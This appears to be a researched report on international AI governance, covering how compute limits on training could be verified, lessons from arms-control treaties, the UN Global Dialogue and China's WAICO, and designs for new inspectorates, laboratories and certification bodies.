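Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work, such as answering hospital staff's questions. One proposed method is to repeat parts of the work. During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy and of the data and code. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some intervals at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals. If the result does not match the next saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences between machines, the record is false. If a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval.

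Inspectors cannot detect undeclared work by repeating the declared work, so they would also use sensors to estimate how much computing a site did and compare this with the declared total. If their estimate is accurate to within 5%, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which amounts to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The largest data centres therefore offer the most room to hide a training run, although they are the easiest to find from space.

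Power use can help inspectors tell what sort of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could distinguish training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. The measurement is taken outside the chip, so it does not rely on the chip's own readings, which an owner can fake.

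The result is encouraging, but it covers one chip at a time. At the same accuracy, one round of measurements across 10,000 chips would misclassify about 300. Repeated measurements would help unless the errors had a common cause, such as an owner disguising training as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the harder task of checking whether a chip's current fits the work its owner has declared.

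Other devices would record data traffic. Baker and colleagues describe taps on the cables between chips, which both sides would inspect before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic at the link between the data centre and the outside world. This leaves far fewer links to guard, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. The method would not detect undeclared data centres.

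Security features built into chips could give inspectors the most detailed information. But the Chinese and American governments would each have to trust that the other country's chips contained no back door. Baker and colleagues expect both the built-in features and the external devices to remain open to evasion until research on them advances substantially.

Human evaluators are available sooner than technical monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays on the subject, Amodei (2026) called evaluators with the same access as employees the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. By November outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and its rival OpenAI had said it would follow. Evaluators may notice things that a power meter cannot, such as a plan to hand most research to AI agents.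 Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that the arrangement is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle the details and publish them.

Embedded evaluators also see nearly all of a company's commercial secrets. The US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic, because in June it barred even the company's own foreign employees from Anthropic's newest models. Each country could use its own evaluators, but it would still have to convince the other that their reports were honest. Relying on whistleblowers raises a similar problem, since an employee who reports a state project may have to flee the country.

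### What arms control checked and missed

Older agreements suggest how long verification takes to develop and where it tends to fail.

| Agreement | What the parties checked | Time to build | What the checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water, mostly with each side's own sensors | Five years of talks | Underground tests, which the treaty allowed |
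| Nuclear safeguards, from 1957 | Declared uranium and plutonium | 40 years before inspectors gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity | Iraq's secret enrichment of uranium before 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing, because it has no inspectors | Never built | A vast Soviet weapons programme, which defectors later described |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | The destruction of missiles, and traffic leaving one factory in each country | Six years, with a break in the talks | According to Washington, a banned Russian missile developed after inspections ended in 2001 |

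Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found the accounts in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a research centre they had visited regularly. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the older safeguards.

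Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on nuclear weapons in some ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, and that figure stays roughly constant. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability, however, falls to about a third each year. Nuclear material also leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a finished training run leaves only files, which the owner can move anywhere. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring or records that nobody can alter, since a 100-day run could start and finish between annual visits. In other ways AI would be easier to check, because fewer countries can make advanced chips than can mine uranium, and a large training run uses more electricity than a secret enrichment plant.

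Inspections can also give away secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, while the United States wanted seven. Each government was weighing the risk of missing a test against the risk of letting in spies or, on the American side, of failing to win support at home. Seismology did not determine either number. The two sides never agreed, so the test ban treaty left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

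Daley warns that advances in AI may make this conflict worse. A more capable system could detect more violations in a data centre's logs, but it could also infer more from them about the owner's methods, so the owner would want to hand over less. He also examines a more modest agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, without limiting what they may train. A state that expected a small lead to become a permanent monopoly would still refuse, because declaring its runs would warn its rival.

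### Whether adequate checks are within reach

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They found a plausible way to deal with every practical difficulty they identified, and one layer of verification could catch what another misses. If six independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would miss fewer than 2% of violations. But the layers may not be independent. A government that controls the electricity company, the data centre and the employees' passports can interfere with several layers at once, which makes a violation much more likely to escape detection.

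Sceptics also point to small clusters, a concern the calculation above supports, and to open-weight models. A developer who starts from a free model avoids most of the cost of training. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of such models to 10²³ operations, which 29 of the chips in the example could complete in 100 days. No current method can find a cluster that small if its owner wants to hide it. A ban on new open-weight releases would not affect the copies people already have.

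How compliance can be checked also depends on what an agreement allows to continue. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is no expert, but Koopmanschap and Barten similarly treat a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a known building is drawing power, but they cannot yet be sure that a data centre serving hospitals is not also training a forbidden model. The new devices matter mainly because they could make a limit less disruptive by letting permitted work continue.

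For the next year or two, existing methods could probably support an agreement to declare training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, particularly if both governments also used their own intelligence. Such an agreement could tolerate some missed runs because its purpose would be to provide warning. The methods are not good enough to support a lasting ban on an AI capability, since a single missed project could be decisive. They also could not support a ban on most uses of AI.

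Much of the dispute can be tested by experiment. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The signatories warn that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes a small group of engineers already working on such technology. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and red teaming, in which one team tries to defeat the checks another has designed.

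A decisive trial would have two parts. In working data centres, one team would hide training runs among ordinary work for several months while inspectors from both countries looked for them. Elsewhere, governments would conceal clusters of different sizes, and the inspectors would try to find them. The organisers should decide beforehand how many missed runs, false accusations and leaked secrets they would accept. If inspectors found all of 29 hidden runs, for example, the organisers could be 95% confident that the method detects at least nine in ten such runs under those conditions.

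They would also have to repeat the trial every year, because the cluster needed for a dangerous ability keeps shrinking. If the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find shrinks more slowly, the sceptics are right about compute caps, even if the first trial goes well. At the rate in the example, inspectors would have to find clusters a third the size of the previous year's.

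## Choosing the members: like-minded groups, the United Nations and WAICO

The choice of members limits what any agreement can do. Inspectors, for example, can enter a data centre only if the country it is in has joined. A few similar states can usually agree on more than a large and varied group. The United Nations represents nearly every country, but its texts tend to be vaguer. States unhappy with both can found their own organisation and write its terms, as China has done with WAICO.

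Unanimous agreement is harder to reach in a larger group. If each state had a 95% chance of accepting a clause, whatever the others did, seven states would all accept it about 70% of the time, 38 states 14% of the time, and 193 states about once in 20,000 attempts. Real states agree more often than this because many follow their allies. A large body can also decide by vote, as the General Assembly did when it appointed its scientific panel over American objections, but losing that vote did not make the United States more willing to cooperate.

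### What like-minded states have agreed

The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code of conduct in about five months in 2023, which would be very fast for the UN. The OECD has gained influence partly because others have adopted its wording. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the same terms as the OECD, so a definition agreed on by a group of mostly wealthy democracies now has legal force.

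The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a remedy when a system violates their rights. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party may apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". So even states with similar values could not agree on one rule for private developers, who build nearly all frontier models.

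The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three from Council of Europe members. After that, a country that is not a Council member and did not help draft the text can join only if it is invited and every party consents. Kenya, for example, would have to accept a text it had no part in writing, and any one party could keep it out. This rule protects the members' common standards, but it gives excluded governments a reason to seek alternatives.

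### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Every government can take part, and companies, researchers and civil society can contribute. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists access to high-performance computing, technical skills, open-source software and open models among the Dialogue's subjects, as well as safety.

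The Dialogue's first cycle consisted of months of consultations and a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance.

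A co-chairs' summary is easy to produce because no government has to approve it. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance. Protecting children, which stood out in the first summary, is a promising subject because few governments would lose power or income by agreeing on it. Limits on frontier models would be far harder to agree on. Two days will not be enough to negotiate either subject, so most of the work has to happen before the meeting.

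The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by then, since António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The change need not disrupt the New York meeting, because the Dialogue is based on a resolution and the president of the General Assembly appoints its co-chairs. It could have more effect on funding, because Guterres called in February 2026 for a voluntary global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion, and a successor with other priorities might spend less time asking donors to contribute. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for the post, so whoever holds it will probably avoid openly taking sides between the United States and China on AI.

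### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO and a 13-point plan for global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The WAICO proposal became a treaty a year later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the founding agreement in Shanghai |
| 30–31 July | Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania sign, making 37 |
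| 6 November | China's legislature approves the agreement, the first approval by any of what are by then 38 founding members |
| 18 November | Russian media report that Russia's government has accepted it |

Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that WAICO's first 29 signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. The Asian signatories include Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the African ones include Ethiopia and Cameroon. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, named the eight countries that signed at the end of July.

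Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Neither account explains how members will vote, what governing bodies WAICO will have or how much each member will pay.

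The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that WAICO has set up a secretariat in Shanghai. But WAICO was still preparing for full operations in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian decree requires the foreign ministry to notify China's government of the acceptance, so China is collecting the ratifications as well as hosting the organisation.

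A signature normally commits a government much less than ratification does. A member that has signed but not ratified can still ask how WAICO will take decisions and who will pay. It will have less bargaining power once it has ratified and the rules are in place.

### China's case and its critics

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and argued that every nation needs a seat at the table. His support makes it harder to describe WAICO simply as a challenge to the UN, although he did not endorse any voting rules or budget.

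The best argument for WAICO is that its members had few alternatives. Togo cannot join the G7 and had no part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention. It has a vote at the UN, but the UN has little computing power or training to offer. An organisation whose main purpose is to spread access to AI could help Togo without ever writing a rule about frontier models.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a wider Chinese effort to set the rules for AI as China's models catch up with American ones. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led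 standards in practice.

One of WAICO's functions is harmonising standards. If China supplies most of the experts, equipment and training, its methods could become the common ones without anybody forcing a vote. This is a serious concern, but wealthy companies have a similar advantage in other standards bodies. Members could judge WAICO by whether it ever adopts a text that China's companies opposed, or pays experts from other countries to draft one.

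Another criticism is that WAICO does not require its members to respect human rights. In practice, the UN does not either, and a safety agreement that admitted only democracies would leave out China. The criticism is stronger for particular uses of AI, such as face recognition, where a WAICO standard could make the technology cheaper and more compatible without limiting how police may use it.

### Two studies that map the institutions

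In *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence*, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025) coded the features of more than a hundred AI governance institutions and the relationships between them. They found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. A government with a problem may therefore find several bodies that claim to deal with it but none that is clearly responsible for it. The data end before the newest bodies appeared and do not cover the institutions' values.

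Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, looked at only 15 institutions and legal texts, but they did code values. They read each one's founding statement or legal text and scored its emphasis on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

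Possible scores range from −2, for a text that fully stresses rights and safety and none of the other three, to +3. Guey and colleagues also scored breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, and emphasis on development from 0 to 2. For their last score, they gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Organisation |
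|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed to admit any state, apply no test of values and focus on development, a combination that no established global body offers. They see it as a case of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. They think it is most likely to work as a place where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums.

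The index treats rights and safety as opposed to sovereignty, development and openness. A body that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as one that gave full weight to development alone, so the index cannot distinguish a broad agenda from a narrow one. The gap between WAICO and the other bodies is also small. If the coders had given UNESCO half a point more for one principle, it would have matched China's 2023 initiative, which Guey and colleagues place in the same corner as WAICO.

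Coding founding statements has another weakness, because a new organisation can make broad promises while a mature law has to be specific. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not formally test whether separate coders would reach the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team published its data, so readers who doubt the scores can change them and see how the results are affected.

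They also made three predictions in June 2026, a month before the signing:

- **Members would mostly be developing countries that Western-led bodies leave out.** This has held so far, and no G7 country has signed.
- **The founding agreement would set no political or values test.** Official accounts mention the purposes of the UN Charter but no such test, so this also seems to hold.
- **Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI**, a group founded in 2020 on shared democratic values that has since merged with the OECD's work on AI. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, which is a small overlap among 38 members.

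These results give the study modest support. The prediction about the Global Partnership nearly follows from the one about developing countries, so they are not independent successes. None of the results shows that WAICO will do anything useful. But it has become more established since June, and with a signed agreement, named members and a secretariat, it would probably now score at least three out of five.

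### What states without frontier AI ask for

These states ask for computing power, trained people, access to models and a say in the rules. In the UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues describe, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Who took part may help explain the difference. Each government counts equally in such a comparison, and most countries have no frontier developers. Many of the companies and campaigners who write to the UN about AI, by contrast, already work on its risks.

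The two priorities, capacity and safety, conflict less than the ranking suggests. A health ministry with no engineers cannot test a diagnostic model in Swahili, however much it cares about safety. If a donor trains ten people to run such tests, the ministry gains both. The priorities do conflict when money for data centres speeds up the use of AI and nobody pays for testers.

| Source | Offer | What the recipient depends on | Say in the rules |
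|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Discussion of access to skills, computing and open models; a proposed $3 billion fund | Voluntary donors | One vote per state in the General Assembly |
| China | 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres, a weather-warning system in 30 countries, free open-weight models | Chinese funding, tools and willingness to keep publishing models | Membership of WAICO |
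| United States | Export packages of American chips, models and applications | Export licences and company policies | None as a customer |

The Chinese figures come from a speech by Xi, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The cooperation centres would work with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The offer is specific enough for anyone to check whether China kept its promise. But 5,000 places over five years is only seven or eight a year for each of the 134 developing countries in the G77. That could help a small ministry train its first AI staff, but it would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

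The UN's proposed fund would be fairer if it let recipients choose their suppliers. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100-class chips would use up $3 billion, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. An equal split would give each G77 country fewer than 750 chips, enough to run models for public services but not to train a frontier model.

The United States offers the strongest technology and probably the best support from suppliers. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, with help from federal lenders. The 18-day hold on Anthropic's models a year later showed buyers that Washington could switch off a product. China's open-weight models do not carry that risk once a customer has downloaded them, but the customer still needs chips, repairs and newer versions.

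None of these offers gives a small state a vote on what frontier developers may build. General Assembly resolutions do not bind companies in California, and WAICO has not adopted any rules for companies in Hangzhou. A state that mainly wants influence over frontier AI may do better by controlling something the developers need, such as a large market, minerals or skilled evaluators.

### How middle powers use the competition

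Middle powers are states with considerable economic or diplomatic weight, but less than the United States or China. Many join several groups rather than commit to one, as do some smaller states. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Brazil belongs to WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 and the WAICO agreement less than two years later.

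Belonging to several groups lets a government compare offers and lose less if one partner cuts it off. But it takes staff time, since a ministry with three AI specialists cannot send one to every meeting. It also works only as long as nobody makes membership exclusive. The Next Web reports that the United States has been telling countries to choose sides, although it had not yet sent a letter on the subject when WAICO was setting up its secretariat. If the United States made chip licences depend on leaving WAICO, Kazakhstan would have to compare what each membership had brought it.

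Other countries specialise. Singapore has no frontier developer, but larger countries have a reason to consult it because it led part of the safety institutes' joint testing. Countries with Telugu or Swahili speakers could specialise in a similar way, since automated judges do badly in both languages.

Countries can also pool resources such as chips. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 chips for one month in every ten. They would need 10,000 chips if each bought its own, but only 1,000 if they took turns. In practice their needs would overlap, so they would have to buy more than 1,000, and laws that keep patient data within a country would rule out some uses. The country with the data centre could also cut off the other nine. The partners would need to agree beforehand on who gets the chips in an emergency.

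### How the choice of members fails

Governments with several bodies to choose from can practise forum shopping, taking a question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want. If national bodies in ISO rejected a Chinese method for labelling AI-generated content, for example, China could propose it in WAICO. American officials could likewise prefer the G7 for a subject on which they expect to lose at the UN. A proposal that reappears almost unchanged in a new forum soon after another has rejected it is a clear sign of forum shopping. Some competition between forums is still useful. Guey and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a fragmented system has real drawbacks but lets forums experiment and adapt. WAICO may already be giving richer countries a reason to offer more training and computing power.

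Declarations without duties are the more common failure. The declaration of India's AI summit has 92 signatories, but it is voluntary, so none of them has to act on it. One test of whether a text contains a duty is whether anyone can describe how a government would breach it. If nobody can, the text may still help officials get to know each other or agree on terms, but it should not count as a limit on anyone.

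A body can also lack the states that matter most for its subject. For AI, the location of leading supercomputers is a rough measure of which states those are. According to the UN panel, 75% are in the United States and 15% are in China.

| Members | Share of this computing power in their territory |
|---|---|
| G7 or OECD | 75–85% |
| WAICO | 15–25% |
| Council of Europe convention, if the United States does not ratify it | up to 10% |
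| United Nations | 100% |

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under President Biden, so US ratification would raise that body's share to at least 75%. The UN's 100% is also misleading, because the United States takes part in UN meetings but rejects global governance of AI.

How much it matters that a country is missing from a group depends on the task. WAICO can train officials in Togo or share weather warnings without the United States, and the G7 can agree on a reporting form for developers without China. Neither group can limit the training of frontier models if developers in the missing country continue. The United States and China could start on such a limit by themselves, but the other 191 UN members could not make up for the absence of either.

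## Designing a new international institution

A new organisation is worth creating only if it can do something that existing ones cannot. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight functions that an international body could perform, from safety research to setting standards, checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and groups them into four types of institution. One type, a scientific commission like the IPCC, now exists as the UN panel. The others are a standards and monitoring organisation, a partnership that develops AI or gives countries access to it, and a joint laboratory for safety research. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee.

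### Seven decisions

| Decision | Main choices | What an existing body does |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Advise, do research, share technology, set rules, check compliance | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research and regulates nobody |
| Powers | Read governments' own reports, audit governments, inspect sites | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators |
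| Voting | One vote per state, weighted votes, reserved seats, consensus | The United States has about 16.5% of votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the biggest decisions need 85% |
| Funding | Fixed shares, voluntary gifts, fees | CERN's members pay according to national income |
| Access to secrets | All staff, a few staff, national regulators only | Governments can brief the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) privately |
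| Sanctions | Publicity, lost trade, referral to the Security Council | The IAEA's board reports violations to the Security Council |
| Exit | Length of notice, duties after leaving | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice |

The choice of function comes first because it determines how much the other design decisions matter. A body that trains regulators in Togo needs steady funding but no access to secret information, while an inspectorate needs both. Fixed contributions are steadier than donations, but a large contributor can still threaten to stop paying. The United States, for example, is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget.

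Voting rules have to keep the strongest states in the institution without leaving the others powerless. The IAEA's statute reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest a similar rule for AI, balanced by seats for states without frontier developers. A country that caught up would then gain influence without renegotiating the treaty.

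An AI body could also handle secrets the way the IAEA does. After inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme, the agency began to use information from national intelligence services. It made staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few see the material and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI body could also consider a safety standard that a government recommended without explaining the technical reason. They admit that other governments would find such a standard less convincing.

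The three months' notice a state must give before leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be too short for an AI agreement. If a large training run takes 100 days, a state could prepare its data centres during the notice period and have a forbidden model about three months after leaving. Longer notice would help, and so would a rule that chips bought under the agreement stay under inspection after a state leaves.

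### An inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for a body like the IAEA to oversee the most capable AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also supported the idea, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). The researcher Haydn Belfield proposes combining an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

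Member states would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check the declarations by the methods described earlier. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), designers would have to specify what inspectors attest, what triggers closer scrutiny and how the response escalates. Inspectors might, for example, attest that a data centre had run no undeclared training. They could return at short notice if its power use did not match its records, and recommend stopping chip deliveries if the owner refused to let them in.

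President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Most states did not have to open all their nuclear material to inspection until the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came into force in 1970, about 17 years after Eisenhower's proposal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, although alliances and American pressure, as well as inspections, discouraged others. Inspections did not stop North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

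Trager and colleagues point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cover only the states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, where most of the relevant data centres are, and either could veto action by the Security Council. Instead of depending on the Council, the two countries could inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles, and let the inspectorate check everyone else. This would be unequal, but so is the nuclear treaty, which nearly every state has joined.

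A lack of political will is a bigger obstacle. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a halt to superintelligence development that would need especially strict inspections, but they concede that governments do not yet have the will for it.

### A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

Ho and colleagues also propose an AI Safety Project, a large laboratory with its own engineers and computing power. Leading developers would agree to let its researchers study their models and look for ways to make them more reliable and harder to misuse. The laboratory would have no power over anyone, so its members would not have to agree on sanctions.

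The physicist Louis de Broglie called for a European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, it took effect in 1954, and the first accelerator started in 1957. CERN's best-known discovery, the Higgs boson, came in 2012. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a less encouraging precedent. Its seven members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. However, the members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, which shows that rivals can share a laboratory.

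CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI safety laboratory could not always publish its results, because a paper on how to break a model's safeguards also helps attackers. Developers might also refuse to share their models, fearing that visiting researchers would copy them. Ho and colleagues reply that researchers can develop many tests with the access an ordinary customer has, and can study the inner workings of older models. This reply has become stronger since 2023, because open-weight models are now so close behind closed ones that a laboratory could study a nearly current model this way without asking its developer.

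The laboratory might still draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most capable models. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places.

### A multinational frontier project

A group of countries could also build frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with considerable AI skills and resources, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that without such a partnership, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese AI or limit their use of it and fall behind.

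Members would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data. Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. The cost of running the model rises with use, so each country could pay for its own users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries could split that cost at about $2 billion each, excluding electricity, staff and the next cluster.

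The blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. France and West Germany launched the first Airbus in 1969. It entered service in 1974, but the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An AI partnership would have to move much faster, because the projected cost of the leading cluster nearly doubles every year. At that rate, the cost of entry would rise more than 20-fold in the almost five years it took to set up CERN.

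The bridge powers would also start far behind. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. The EU's five planned "gigafactories" would have at least 500,000 chips by 2027. Those chips may be faster, but 500,000 is less than half the American number two years earlier. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with much less money. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those researchers work in America, though, so the partnership would have to persuade them to move.

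Good open-weight models are free, so a finance minister might question the need to spend billions. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to prevent the release of open-weight models once they become dangerous enough. The US government's order in June 2026 barring foreigners from two Anthropic models makes that more plausible, although those models were closed.

The main safety drawback is that the partnership would add another competitor to the AI race. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could also make falling behind less disastrous for a state. This benefit seems more likely to outweigh the drawback if the partnership accepts outside testing and limits on how fast it develops AI.

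### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on minimum rules. These might require licences for training large models, for the companies that do it and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country's regulator applies the rules to its own companies. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
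3. The organisation audits whether each country has adopted the rules and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

Company secrets would mostly stay with national regulators. This should make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept than foreign inspections.

Suppose a country gains 5 from lax rules because its companies save on testing and release products sooner. It also exports AI services worth 40 at a profit margin of 20%, which earns it 8. If every foreign market requires certification, lax rules would gain the country 5 but lose it the 8 from exports, so it does better by complying. If some large markets don't require certification, it would lose less than 8 and may do better with lax rules.

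| Markets that require certification | Profit lost without a certificate | Net gain from lax rules | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | −3 | Comply |
| All except one that buys 30% of the exports | 5.6 | −0.6 | Comply |
| All except one that buys 40% | 4.8 | +0.2 | Keep lax rules |
| Only those that buy 30% | 2.4 | +2.6 | Keep lax rules |

The country complies only if the markets that require certification buy more than 62.5% of its exports. Even then, it may not comply if it can sell the refused goods elsewhere. Denying it chips would make compliance more likely. If it lost another 2 this way, it would comply even if the market that buys 40% of its exports didn't require certification, because its total loss would be 6.8.

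Trager and colleagues would consider making the import ban a condition of certification. Members could then stop enforcing the rules only by agreeing to change them. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, it could set off a cascade. In the example, losing the market that buys 40% is enough to make the country relax its rules. Companies in other certified countries would then ask for the same freedom, and more markets might leave.

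Certification also has the least influence over the largest states. A country with a huge home market might gain 50 units from lax rules and lose only 8 abroad. The system could spread rules that the big markets already wanted, but it could hardly impose rules on the United States.

Such a system can start quickly but take decades to mature, as ICAO did. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated its founding convention in about five weeks, and the organisation opened in 1947. But the United States began to assess other countries' aviation regulators only in 1992, and ICAO's mandatory audits began in 1999. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation explain part of the decline, and flying had become much safer before the audits began.

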